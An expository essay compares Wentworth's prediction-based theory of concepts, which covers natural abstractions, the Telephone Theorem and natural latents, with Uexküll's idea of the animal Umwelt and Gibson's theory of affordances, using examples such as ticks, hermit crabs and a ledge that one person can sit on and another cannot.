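# Affordances, perceptual worlds and the prediction-based account of concepts

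## What does it mean to say that concepts are summaries for prediction?

A concept is a way of treating many different things as one kind. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes such a grouping right. On one account, a stone belongs with pebbles, bricks and lumps of concrete because they have a similar composition and sink, hold heat and crack under a hammer in similar ways. On a rival account, it belongs with whatever a given person can use in the same way. A stone that fits the hand then belongs with apples and snowballs because the person can throw all of them, and a knee-high stone belongs with stools and tree stumps because the person can sit on them.

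The idea of grouping things by use has roots in James Gibson's ecological psychology and the work of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. Gibson used *affordance* to mean a possibility for action that the environment offers an animal, whether good or bad for it. Uexküll held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, made up of what the animal can perceive and act on. If concepts depend on what someone can do with things, a toddler and an adult will sort the same stones differently, and neither will be wrong.

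Grouping by composition and behaviour fits the prediction-based account, in which a concept is a compact summary of the information about a thing that helps to predict other things. This definition doesn't refer to the predictor's body or purposes. John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, gave the account a mathematical form. He wanted to know whether people and machines would share concepts, but the mathematics applies to any mind in any environment. A mind with only such summaries may be able to work out which stones it can throw, depending on what information the summaries keep.

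### Information and summaries

The basic measure is *mutual information*: how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows Y. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result. A perfectly reliable report carries one bit. If in one case out of a hundred the friend ignores the coin and names a side at random, the report still carries 0.955 of a bit, and at one case in ten it carries 0.714, by the figures in *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*. The measure takes no account of what a bit is good for. A bit about whether the stone is too hot to touch and a bit about which of its faces points north count the same.

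Two variables can carry information about each other and yet have nothing more to tell once a third is known. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the example of a die with an unknown bias. A long run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it suggests that somebody has loaded the die. For a person who already knows exactly how the die is loaded, the earlier rolls are no help with the next one. The rolls are then *conditionally independent* given the bias:

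P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z).

A *summary statistic* is a function of some data that keeps everything in the data that bears on a given question. If X is the data and Y the thing in question, the function f qualifies when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that a person who has only f(X) predicts Y as well as a person who has all of X. (Textbooks call this a *sufficient* statistic.) With the die, a tally of how often each face came up will do, and one can forget the order of the rolls.

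The standard physical example is a gas in a closed container. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, each with a position and a velocity, but predicting what the gas will be like in an hour requires almost none of this detail. Its pressure, volume and temperature provide nearly all the information useful for the prediction, because the molecules collide chaotically and every collision magnifies any uncertainty about their paths. If someone has just stirred the gas, a description of the currents will also improve the forecast for a while.

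However, how useful a summary is depends on what is being predicted. Predicting where one particular molecule will be a billionth of a second from now mainly requires its position and velocity, and pressure and temperature are almost no help. A theory of concepts as summaries for prediction therefore needs an account of which predictions matter.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth answers that the questions that count are about things far away, meaning things separated by many intermediate steps. The state of the gas an hour from now is far from its present state in this sense, and two transistors on the same chip are far apart if a signal has to go through many other components to get from one to the other. Any long stretch of space or time involves many steps, because physical influence passes only between neighbours. Each step adds noise, and the accumulated noise obscures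 most of the detail about the source.

In a progress report of 2021, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the *natural abstraction hypothesis* into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
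- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, the world might abstract well even if people use categories that don't match its abstractions, and "things to sit on" is an obvious candidate for such a category. Wentworth therefore proposed a separate test for each claim. To test abstractability, one would simulate a realistic system in detail and measure how many dimensions the far-reaching information has. To test human-compatibility, one would check whether people recognise the summaries from such a simulation. To test convergence, one would train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, and look for those abstractions inside the trained system.

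There is some informal evidence for the last two claims. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had narrowed down the candidate meanings before hearing it. They also cite signs that different neural networks arrive at similar internal representations, many of which people can interpret. The word-learning argument is good evidence that people share concepts, but it is weaker evidence for the prediction-based account in particular. A baby and its parents share hands, legs and needs as well as an environment, so a defender of action-relative concepts would also expect them to agree. The evidence from neural networks that learn from human text and photographs has a similar weakness, because that material is already sorted by human interests.

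### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth expects so little to survive at a distance because of a mathematical result he sets out in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on be the later versions, where each version depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it.

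1. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original. So I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ), which information theorists know as the data processing inequality.
2. Mutual information never falls below zero. A quantity that cannot rise and has a floor must approach some limit, so after enough steps each further step loses almost nothing.
3. Now take a step that loses nothing at all. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the probabilities that a listener who has heard Mₙ should give to each possible original message. Hearing Mₙ₊₁ as well would not change them, because Mₙ₊₁ was made from Mₙ alone. And since the step lost nothing, a listener who has heard Mₙ₊₁ would gain nothing from also hearing Mₙ. Both listeners must therefore hold the same probabilities: fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), with probability 1.
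4. There is thus a quantity that has exactly the same value in both layers and that contains everything either layer has to tell about the original.

Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. Conserved quantities are the familiar examples in physics. In the long run, information about the source disappears unless a quantity of this kind carries it. In the game, the length of the message might reach the last player even when every word has changed, if each player keeps the length they heard.

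To apply this to the physical world, one replaces the players with layers of matter or moments of time, each of which screens off everything before it from everything after it. Between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the kitchen, the layers are shells of air. The air in the outer shells is cooler than the toaster, but no information is lost if the difference is predictable, because one can correct for it. For a box of gas, the layers are successive moments. The energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay constant from one moment to the next, and from these one can work out the temperature, density and pressure. The textbook description of a gas therefore follows from the theorem and the conservation laws, without anyone having to decide beforehand that temperature was a concept worth having.

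A constraint can be approximate at every finite distance, as long as it becomes exact in the limit. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, with a small independent error each time, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. No individual piece preserves the original length, but the average over all the pieces in a generation changes less and less from one generation to the next, because there are more errors to cancel out. In the end, that average is as good as a single measurement of the original string. Making many copies of something is therefore another way to carry information far.

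The theorem also makes abstractions easier to find. Directly computing the information one region of a large system has about a distant one requires summing over every possible state of the noise in between, which is infeasible in general. The theorem lets us instead solve equations to find functions that agree across neighbouring layers. Wentworth also believes that human concepts are estimates of such constraints, but this goes beyond the theorem.

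### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem requires an endless sequence of layers. In their later work Wentworth and Lorell need only two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which they usually picture as separate in space or time. They look for a variable Λ that satisfies two conditions. (It is a *latent* variable, one that nobody observes directly.) The condition of *mediation* is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

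P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* means that either part on its own is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives the example of Alice and Bob watching one room through cameras in opposite corners. The natural latent is the contents of the room. Each of them can tell the contents from their own picture, and given the contents, neither picture gives any more information about the other. Mediation ensures that Λ includes everything the two pictures share, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing that only one of them shows. For two well-separated portions of a gas at equilibrium, the natural latent is the temperature.

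The main theorem of 2025 concerns translation between two minds. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Their models can otherwise differ in any way. Then Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Bob's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it captures everything they have in common. If Alice can compute her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's variable determines it. For the converse, X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, and so does X₂, so Bob might have picked either. Alice's guarantee must hold in both cases, so she must be able to compute her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Therefore, if Alice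 and Bob both have natural latents over the same two parts, each can compute the other's.

The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a person flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree. Someone who knows the second batch still has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

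The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree about what to predict and with what probability, and that they divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. It does not imply that either of them will form a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell argue intuitively that a system forced to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to arrive at the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that mediates. If Alice tracks a property of a stone because it bears on whether she can lift it, the guarantee covers that variable only if it also meets both conditions.

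Exact natural latents rarely exist. In the case of the coin and the friend, if one report in a hundred is random, the coin and the report still share 0.955 of a bit of mutual information. But there is no variable that both determine exactly, because every combination of toss and report has become possible. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* announces a similar result, with proofs to follow, for systems whose variables jointly follow a bell curve. It states that, except in degenerate cases, a variable that satisfies exact redundancy is independent of the whole system. Applying the theory to real things therefore means working with approximate latents and tracking the errors.

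Wentworth and Lorell use two versions of the conditions: a strict, deterministic one, in which each part nearly determines Λ, and a looser, stochastic one, in which each of the three variables X₁, X₂ and Λ mediates between the other two. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, posted in August 2025, they said that stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in a dataset and claimed to prove that wherever one exists, a comparably good deterministic latent does too. Alfred and Jeremy spent about twenty hours on the proof and found a fatal flaw in one step, as they report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. According to the discussion of it, the deterministic latent is comparably good when the errors are added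 together, but it may leave more dependence unexplained than the stochastic one. The new proof is two months old, and a result this important to the theory needs much more time for scrutiny.

### A test in simulation

Wentworth tested abstractability in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) using a random network of 50,000 variables. Each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it, plus independent Gaussian noise. The links follow a triangulation of points on a plane, so most pairs of variables are far apart, as in physical space. He chose small regions of the network, calculated the covariance matrix between the variables in one region and those in another, and counted the matrix's independent dimensions. In a Gaussian system, that count is the number of variables a complete summary needs.

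Two distant regions of 109 and 129 variables were related through at most 7 dimensions, and probably about 3, because the remaining values were too small to distinguish from rounding error. Wentworth then paired the first region with a different distant region and found at most 8 dimensions, again probably about 3. Other runs gave broadly similar results, so the answer is somewhere between 3 and 10, depending on the cut-off. More interestingly, the two largest components of the first region's summary were almost the same for both pairs, with correlations of about 0.996. This matters because if each distant region had needed a different summary, there would be no reason to speak of a single concept.

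Wentworth also checked whether the method had only rediscovered the edge of each region, since the variables on the edge always screen off the interior. As he enlarged a region, its edge grew but the summary stayed the same size, which counts against that explanation. In random graphs with no spatial layout, where no two variables are more than a few steps apart, the summaries came to 10 or 12 variables and overlapped less reliably. This fits the idea that the compression comes from distance.

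This work concerns only abstractability, and its method assumes smooth behaviour and small noise. Those assumptions rule out chaos, which is what wipes out the details in the gas. Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by combining local linear approximations, but he gave that up within six months because a small neighbourhood of states doesn't show what chaos will erase. The work also doesn't address human-compatibility, because nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network. Nor does the network contain agents. One reader objected in the comments that a system with a goal adjusts many variables together to hold some quantity steady, and that a random network would rarely contain such a pattern.

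The simulation also did not include a learner, so it has no bearing on convergence. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a more relevant theorem in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* They show that a machine learning training method called LeJEPA recovers the underlying variables of an environment, up to a linear transformation, from distorted observations. The theorem covers a broad class of environments in which those variables change by a fixed rule plus random noise. Two learners that both succeeded would therefore represent the same space of facts, although they might use different combinations of those variables as their units. The theorem shows convergence for one training method, whereas Wentworth's claim is about a wide variety of minds.

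### Criticism

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the theory in March 2023, after writing out full proofs of some results that Wentworth had only sketched. Their most damaging point is that the Telephone Theorem does not show that the surviving summary is small, which is the whole claim of abstractability. Wentworth conceded this, saying he had been overexcited and had relied on intuitions from physics. In a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, Lang had called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to saying that the right probabilities are all one needs for a prediction and that losses cannot go on for ever. The reviewers also objected that everyday concepts belong to middle distances. The speed of a spinning gear matters to somebody standing next to it but not to anybody in another galaxy, so it would be lost in the infinite limit that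 the theorem describes. Wentworth agreed, and the later work on approximate latents partly answers the objection. He also agreed that the theory leaves out how minds encode information, so that an encrypted fact counts as fully present even if no one could ever decipher it. The reviewers argued too that the result depends on the choice of variables. If two particles always lie on the same side of a point, their positions share information, but this shared information can vanish when the pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth disagreed, answering that physical locality strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, but the reviewers doubted this because physicists use the centre of mass all the time. Finally, the reviewers worried that there had been no major experiment in the two years since Wentworth announced a plan to test the hypothesis.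 He replied that he had run small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that the details still missing from the theory made it hard to know what a bigger experiment would be measuring.

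## What did Jakob von Uexküll mean by saying that each species has its own world?

Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) was a German-speaking biologist from Estonia who first studied the physiology of sea animals. He called the world in which an animal lives its *Umwelt*, the ordinary German word for "environment". He explained the idea to general readers in two short books, of 1934 and 1940, which are published together in English as *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (2010). That edition translates *Umwelt* as "environment", while an older translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*, keeps the German word.

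Uexküll asks the reader to imagine a flowering meadow and to draw a bubble around each animal in it. The bubble holds only what that animal can perceive or affect. Experiments of his time suggested that honey-gathering bees tell only two kinds of shape apart, open and closed, so in his picture of the bee's bubble the blossoms become stars, the buds become circles, and the rest of the meadow is left out. He used the word "surroundings" for what a human observer sees around the animal. The animal's Umwelt, the world inside its bubble, is only a part of these surroundings. Uexküll compares the tick, which picks out one smell from everything around it, to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake.

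An animal's Umwelt consists of everything it perceives (its perceptual world, or *Merkwelt*) and everything it brings about (its world of effects, or *Wirkwelt*). Uexküll held that these two halves form a single closed unit, and he used a diagram he called the functional circle to explain how they connect.

### The functional circle and the tick

Physiologists of the time described behaviour as a chain of reflexes in which a stimulus excites a sense organ, the excitation travels along the nerves, and a muscle moves. Uexküll extended this chain into a loop that runs through the object and back to the animal. A property of the object serves as a cue, the animal acts, and the action changes the object or the animal's contact with it. That change ends the cue, and the action stops. For example, a thirsty person who sees a full glass empties it, which removes the sight that prompted the drinking.

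His main example is the tick. A female that has mated climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, but her skin is sensitive to light, which guides her upwards. There she waits, and if a mammal comes by, three circles follow one another:

1. The skin glands of all mammals give off butyric acid. When the smell reaches the tick, she lets go of the twig and falls.
2. The fall brings her into collision with the animal's hair. Contact now replaces the smell as her cue, and she starts to run about.
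3. The running brings her to a bare patch of skin. Its warmth replaces the contact as her cue, and she stops running and bores in.

If the tick lands on something cold, she has missed her prey and must climb back up. Otherwise she fills herself with blood, drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies. When experimenters offered ticks liquids other than blood behind artificial membranes, the ticks drank anything at the right temperature. Uexküll concluded that they have no sense of taste.

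Uexküll says that each effect "extinguishes" the cue before it. The cue no longer controls what the tick does, though it may still be physically present. The smell of the skin, for example, is presumably stronger when the tick is on the mammal than it was when the tick was on the twig.

Of the hundreds of physical and chemical effects a mammal's body produces, only three matter to the tick: the smell of butyric acid, hair and warm skin. Uexküll's explanation was that all mammals share these three and the tick needs them. People know "mammal" only as an abstraction, since any mammal they meet is a dog, a deer or a neighbour, but Uexküll thought the tick meets a mammal and nothing more specific. The tick has something like an action-relative concept, which groups mice, deer and humans by what a tick can do with them. This concept coincides with a zoological class only because the three effects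 normally occur together. When an experimenter separates them, the tick bores into a membrane instead of a mammal.

### The tick in modern biology

Much of the detail in Uexküll's account of the tick is wrong. Ticks that lie in ambush generally don't drop on their hosts. They cling to passing animals, according to *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2*, which lists carbon dioxide, other odours, body heat, infrared radiation and vibration among the cues they sense while they wait. Uexküll did allow that large animals might brush the tick off her twig. Other species crawl after their hosts instead of waiting. A review, *Current Knowledge on Chemosensory-Related Candidate Molecules Potentially Involved in Tick Olfaction*, reports that carbon dioxide attracted more ticks of two American species than other components of breath did. Butyric acid does attract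 the black-legged tick of North America, *Ixodes scapularis*, and the common European species *Ixodes ricinus* responds to several mammal odours.

Uexküll also believed that nothing reaches the tick until a mammal comes along. But according to *CO2 flagging*, a paper on methods of collecting ticks, *I. ricinus* senses changes in light and can start moving at nightfall, when it is less likely to dry out. Tomkins, Aungier and colleagues add that warmth makes these ticks more likely to wait for a host, until the dry air forces them down to the soil for water. Cues also differ between species. *CO2 flagging* cites larvae of one species that respond to shade and heat but not to carbon dioxide or the smell of a host, and another species in which about half the ticks respond to a single shake of the surface under them.

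Ticks also respond differently to different mammals. One species, *Rhipicephalus microplus*, feeds only on cattle and their relatives. *Similar Trajectories in Current Alcohol Consumption and Tick-Borne Diseases*, an article on whether drinking makes people more attractive to ticks, divides host selection into two phases. General signs such as breath, heat and vibration alert the tick to a passing animal. Once aboard, the tick accepts or rejects the host by more specific signs, such as individual body odour. *Exploiting a natural instance of vertebrate-posed chemical aposematism for tick bite prevention* reports that a compound given off by several vertebrates repels *Ixodes scapularis*, although it leaves open over what distance such odours work. Ticks' sense organs are also not fully understood. Ticks have a cluster of smell receptors, called Haller's organ, on each front leg, but Städele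 (2024), in *The black-legged tick Ixodes scapularis detects CO2 without the Haller's organ*, found that this species can sense carbon dioxide without it.

The general outline of the story is more accurate. Ticks respond to a small part of what is going on around them, and they find a meal in stages, with each action bringing them within reach of the next cue. The count of three cues is wrong, and it never quite matched Uexküll's own account, in which the tick also uses light to find her way up.

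The longer list of cues changes the comparison with the prediction-based account. Uexküll's tick has one cue for each action. Ticks as now understood have many partial signs that a host is near. This is easy to describe in terms of information, because each sign on its own reduces uncertainty about whether a host is near. But a tick may respond to each sign separately rather than combine them into an estimate.

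### Functional tone

The circle explains how an action starts and stops. Uexküll added the idea of *functional tone* (the 2010 translation mostly uses "effect tone") to explain why an animal treats different things as the same. An object gets its tone from the action the animal can perform with it.

One of Uexküll's examples came from experiments with a dog that had learned to jump onto a chair at the command "chair". When the experimenters removed the chair and repeated the command, the dog looked for something else to sit on, and used boxes, shelves and overturned footstools. For the dog, these things had a sitting tone, and specifically a canine one, since many of them were no use as seats for people. A swivel stool was too smooth for the dog and so had no sitting tone, although a person could sit on it. One could also describe this as a trained response spreading to objects that were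 similar in that a dog could sit on them, a category that human names for furniture don't mark.

The same object can have different tones for different animals. An oak is a few cords of timber to a forester and a demon to a little girl who sees a face in its bark. It is a roof to the fox that dens among its roots, and its branches are a protective wall to the owl. To a squirrel, the oak is something to climb. To an ant, the furrowed bark is a hunting ground with peaks and valleys, and the rest of the tree plays no part in its world.

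The tone can also change for a single animal. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and carry sea anemones on them as protection against squid. Uexküll describes what happens when such a crab meets an anemone:

- A crab that has its shell but has lost its anemones plants the new one on the shell.
- A crab that has lost its shell too tries, in vain, to crawl inside the anemone.
- A crab that has both but has gone hungry for some time starts to eat it.

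The anemone and the crab's sense organs are the same each time, so the difference must come from the crab's state.

Uexküll applied the idea to people as well. In one of his examples, a paving stone in a country road has a "path tone" because it supports the walker's foot. When a dog attacks and the walker picks the stone up to throw it, the stone takes on a "throwing tone", although its weight, hardness and chemical composition haven't changed. In another example, a builder sets a curved glass bowl into a wall as a window, where its transparency is essential and its curvature incidental. The reverse is true if someone stands the same bowl on a table and fills it with flowers. In the terms of the prediction-based account, each use involves a different question about the bowl, and each question has its own summary statistic.

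Uexküll concluded from such cases that an animal can distinguish as many objects as it can perform actions. This is too strong, at least for people, who can tell a red chair from an otherwise identical blue one and sit on both in the same way. He could reply that naming a colour or pointing to a chair is also an action. But if every act of telling things apart counts as an action, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about animals from it.

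### Three claims in one

The statement that each species has its own world can mean that animals detect different signals, that they sort what they detect by its use to them, or that each lives in a private subjective world. Uexküll held all three views and moved between them freely, but they need different kinds of support.

The claim about signals is the most secure, and the tick supports it even after all the corrections. Two more of Uexküll's examples show that the claim about sorting is separate. He reports that certain moths can hear only a single high-pitched tone, the one that bats make, and that the squeak of a glass stopper has the same effect on them. Brightly coloured moths fly off at the sound and camouflaged moths settle, so they respond to the same signal in opposite ways. Earthworms and people, by contrast, can sort the parts of a leaf in the same way using different signals.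 A worm has to pull a leaf into its hole by the tip, or the leaf jams. A person would recognise the tip by its shape, but worms can recognise it by taste, even when an experimenter has torn the leaf into small pieces.

Animals' behaviour provides good evidence that they sort objects by use, but weaker evidence that the use is part of what they perceive, which is what Uexküll most wanted to show. The hungry crab may perceive the anemone just as it did before and differ only in its response, which is now to eat it. Watching the crab can't settle this, because that requires experiments that test perception separately from action.

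The philosopher Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, points out that Uexküll used the word Umwelt both for the selection of features that matter to a species, which a scientist can study from outside, and for a private stream of experience, seen from inside. Only individuals have experiences, so on the second reading each tick would have its own world, and the phrase "each species has its own world" would be inaccurate.

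The inside view comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in the eighteenth century that space and time are forms the human mind gives to experience, and that nobody can know what things are like apart from that experience. Hemann (2023), in *Sinnlichkeit and Planmäßigkeit*, traces how Uexküll extended this idea to the role of the body and to animals. For example, Uexküll attributed our experience of three-dimensional space to the three semicircular canals of the inner ear, which lie roughly at right angles to one another. By 1928 he was writing that "All reality is subjective appearance".

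Uexküll moves from biology to philosophy in his remarks on time. He reports that a zoological institute in Rostock kept ticks alive for eighteen years without food. He defines a moment as the shortest stretch of time in which a subject notices no change. For humans it lasts an eighteenth of a second, and for other animals it is longer or shorter. He argues that no animal could endure eighteen years of sameness, so the waiting tick must be in a state like sleep, in which time stands still for it. He then concludes that there can be no time without a living subject. This doesn't follow, because his own account depends on eighteen years having passed in Rostock while the ticks waited.

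Uexküll answered that the calendar belongs to the human Umwelt, as do the surroundings in which we see the tick, and that a single world common to all living things is an illusion. This position is consistent, but no observation of an animal could count for or against it, because the observer is always inside a human world. It therefore rests on Kant's philosophy. The many roles of the oak don't support it either. Uexküll thought that anyone who added up all the tree's properties would get only chaos, since its wood is hard for most creatures but soft for a wasp that drills into it to lay her eggs. But a suitcase that is heavy for a child and light for an adult has only one weight, and the hardness of the oak, together with the build of the wasp, explains why she gets through. His research didn't require private worlds in any case, since he says that he doesn't ask how butyric acid smells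 to a tick, only whether it matters to her.

Uexküll rejected Darwin and credited the close fit between animals and their surroundings to a plan of Nature, in which tick and mammal correspond like two voices in a piece of music. He argued that gradual changes could not have given the hermit crab a tail for gripping shells, and that the wind has acted on clouds for far longer than on dandelions without giving a cloud a lasting form. But dandelions can evolve because, unlike clouds, they leave offspring that inherit their shape. Natural selection also accounts for the tick's cues, since ticks that respond to signs of a host get more meals and leave more young. Without the plan, there is no reason to accept his claim that all animals fit their worlds equally perfectly. Selection requires only a fit that is good enough, so moths can survive even if they flee from a glass stopper.

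One can accept Uexküll's claims about signals and sorting without accepting Kant's philosophy or the plan. Feiten describes how the idea that animals directly perceive what they can do with an object first influenced Gestalt psychology and later became central to ecological psychology, where Gibson combined it with the view that all animals live in one world.

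## What is an affordance, and does it belong to the world or to the animal?

James Gibson made up the noun "affordance" to refer to an animal and its environment together. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, he defined the affordances of the environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Level ground affords walking, and the edge of a cliff affords falling off. A knife affords cutting or injury, depending on how a person handles it.

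Gibson's main example is a surface that an animal can stand on. The surface must be:

- nearly horizontal,
- nearly flat,
- extended enough for the size of the animal,
- rigid enough for the animal's weight.

A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but how much is enough depends on the animal. The surface of a pond holds up a water bug but lets a horse sink. Gibson overstated the point when he concluded that one can't measure an affordance the way physicists measure things, since one can weigh the horse and test the ground in ordinary units. The reason to compare those two numbers comes from the horse's need for footing, not from physics.

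If the surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, whatever its colour or texture and whether it is a ledge or a couch. A surface that is knee-high to an adult is too high for a child, so it can be a seat for one and not the other. Similarly, a person can grasp an object if two of its opposite sides are closer together than the span of the hand. In Gibson's example, a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Experimenters later made such comparisons between body and object precise, beginning with stairs.

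### Demand character and the postbox

Gibson took the idea from the Gestalt psychologists, who held that people perceive organised wholes instead of piecing them together from separate sensations. They had noticed that the value of a thing seems as immediate as its colour. Kurt Koffka wrote in 1935 that a fruit says "Eat me" and water says "Drink me", and he called this pull the *demand character* of a thing. Kurt Lewin called it *Aufforderungscharakter*, which one translator translated as "invitation character" and another as "valence". Lewin drew valences as arrows pushing a person towards or away from an object.

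According to Gibson, neither man could fit these pulls into physics, so both placed them in experience. Koffka distinguished the "geographical" object in the street from the "behavioural" object in somebody's experience. On his account, a postbox has a demand character only for a person with a letter to post, and that character belongs to the behavioural postbox.

Gibson replied that there is only one postbox. It affords posting letters to any letter-writing human in a community with a postal system, even one with nothing to post. A person with a letter may feel drawn to the box, but everyone over the age of six knows what it is for and where to find the nearest one. On Gibson's account, a person's needs affect which affordances they notice, but not which ones exist. Vetter's *Perceiving Potentiality* uses an example from the philosopher Susanna Siegel to illustrate the difference between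 seeing an affordance and feeling drawn to act on it. During a conversation, someone may see that they could brush aside a tuft of hair hanging over the other person's eye, yet feel no urge to do it.

An affordance can still change in other ways. If the post office closes, the postbox no longer affords posting letters, even if nobody touches it. If a walker breaks a leg, the stairs no longer afford climbing for them. Gibson's claim that affordances stay constant applies to changes in an animal's needs, not its abilities, and the two are sometimes hard to separate. A tired hiker, for example, wants to stop and also can't lift their feet as high as before.

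Affordances don't depend on whether anyone perceives them correctly either. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested crawling infants on a sheet of strong glass that extended over a drop. Many infants patted the glass but would not crawl onto it. The glass would have held them, so it afforded support even though it didn't look like it did.

### One environment or many worlds?

Gibson defined the *niche* of a species as a set of affordances, which describes how an animal lives more than where it lives. He warned against confusing a niche with a "private world". He agreed that what animals do depends on what they perceive, but he denied that they therefore act in a private environment. The earth, air and water existed before there were animals, and had to stay fairly constant for animals to evolve. He held that the environment exists independently of the organisms that need it to live. He applied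 the same reasoning to culture, and treated artefacts as parts of the one natural environment, which people have altered.

Much of this is compatible with Uexküll's biology. Both men held that one object can offer different things to different animals, as the oak does to the fox and the ant. Both also thought that animal and environment imply each other, as Gibson wrote of an animal and its niche. But Gibson explained the match between them by saying that the world formed the animals, with no need for a plan of Nature. He also thought there might be niches that no animal has yet occupied, whereas for Uexküll things have meaning only in the world of some subject.

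Uexküll and Gibson disagree most clearly about needs. For Uexküll, the tone of the sea anemone changes with what the hermit crab lacks. In Gibson's terms, the anemone always affords protection and food, and the crab's state determines which it acts on. The anemone never affords a home, even to the crab that tries to crawl inside. A thing can therefore have a tone for an animal without having the matching affordance. Uexküll's tick is a similar case if the warm membrane it bores into has no blood behind it. The infants on the glass show the reverse, an affordance that the animal doesn't perceive.

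Feiten distinguishes two uses of the word Umwelt, which makes the two views easier to reconcile. The word can mean an animal's private stream of experience, which Gibson rejects, or a selection of features, which he can accept as part of the common environment. That selection would still differ from a niche, because a niche includes things that are good or bad for the animal whether or not it can detect them.

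### Four definitions

Gibson left it unclear what sort of thing an affordance is. In 1977 he defined it as a specific combination of the properties of a thing's substance and surfaces, taken with reference to an animal, but he called this definition "subject to revision". In 1979 he wrote that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like". Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007) observe in *To afford or not to afford* that readers can find quotations from Gibson to support contradictory views. Vetter argues that "subjective" is unhelpful here, because the supposedly subjective side of an affordance is only its relation to an animal; a ledge can be too high for a toddler regardless of anyone's opinion.

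A stone ledge 45 centimetres high is about knee-high to an adult and chest-high to a toddler. The adult can sit on it, but the toddler can only hold on to it to stay upright. Does the affordance of sitting belong to the ledge or to the adult?

Michael Turvey answered in 1992 that the affordance belongs to the ledge, as a *disposition*. A disposition is a property like fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. Turvey thought that dispositions come in matching pairs, so salt would not be soluble if there were no water to dissolve it. The ledge's disposition to be sat on matches a disposition of the adult, the ability to sit, which Turvey called an *effectivity*. In suitable circumstances, the two together produce an act of sitting, which neither the ledge nor the adult could produce alone. As Vetter reads Turvey, the ledge has its disposition as long as somebody somewhere has the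 matching ability, even though the toddler does not.

Turvey also held that a disposition always shows itself in suitable circumstances. Salt dissolves in water, but an adult beside a ledge may remain standing. Thomas Stoffregen objected that affordances are what an animal can do, not what it must do. Turvey's defenders could include the wish to sit among the circumstances and say that the adult would sit down if she tried. Vetter thinks this is still too strong, because an object of the right size affords grasping to an infant even though most of the infant's attempts fail. She still treats affordances as dispositions, but she takes a disposition to be a possibility that comes in degrees. A champagne glass breaks easily and a rock only with difficulty, but both can break. Similarly, a ledge could afford sitting more to one child than to another.

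Edward Reed was more interested in evolution. In his 1996 book *Encountering the World*, he described affordances as resources that an animal may or may not come to use. Natural selection favours animals that can exploit the resources around them, so those resources must already exist. For example, a berry might be nourishing to any animal with a certain kind of gut before any such animal has evolved. Reed related affordances to whole populations instead of individuals. This suits the theory of evolution but makes the definition less useful for explaining what one animal does next. The adult and the toddler belong to the same population, so we can't tell which of them can sit on the ledge just from knowing that it affords sitting to humans. Vetter also notes that Reed sometimes ties affordances to abilities that the population already has, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the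 resources come first.

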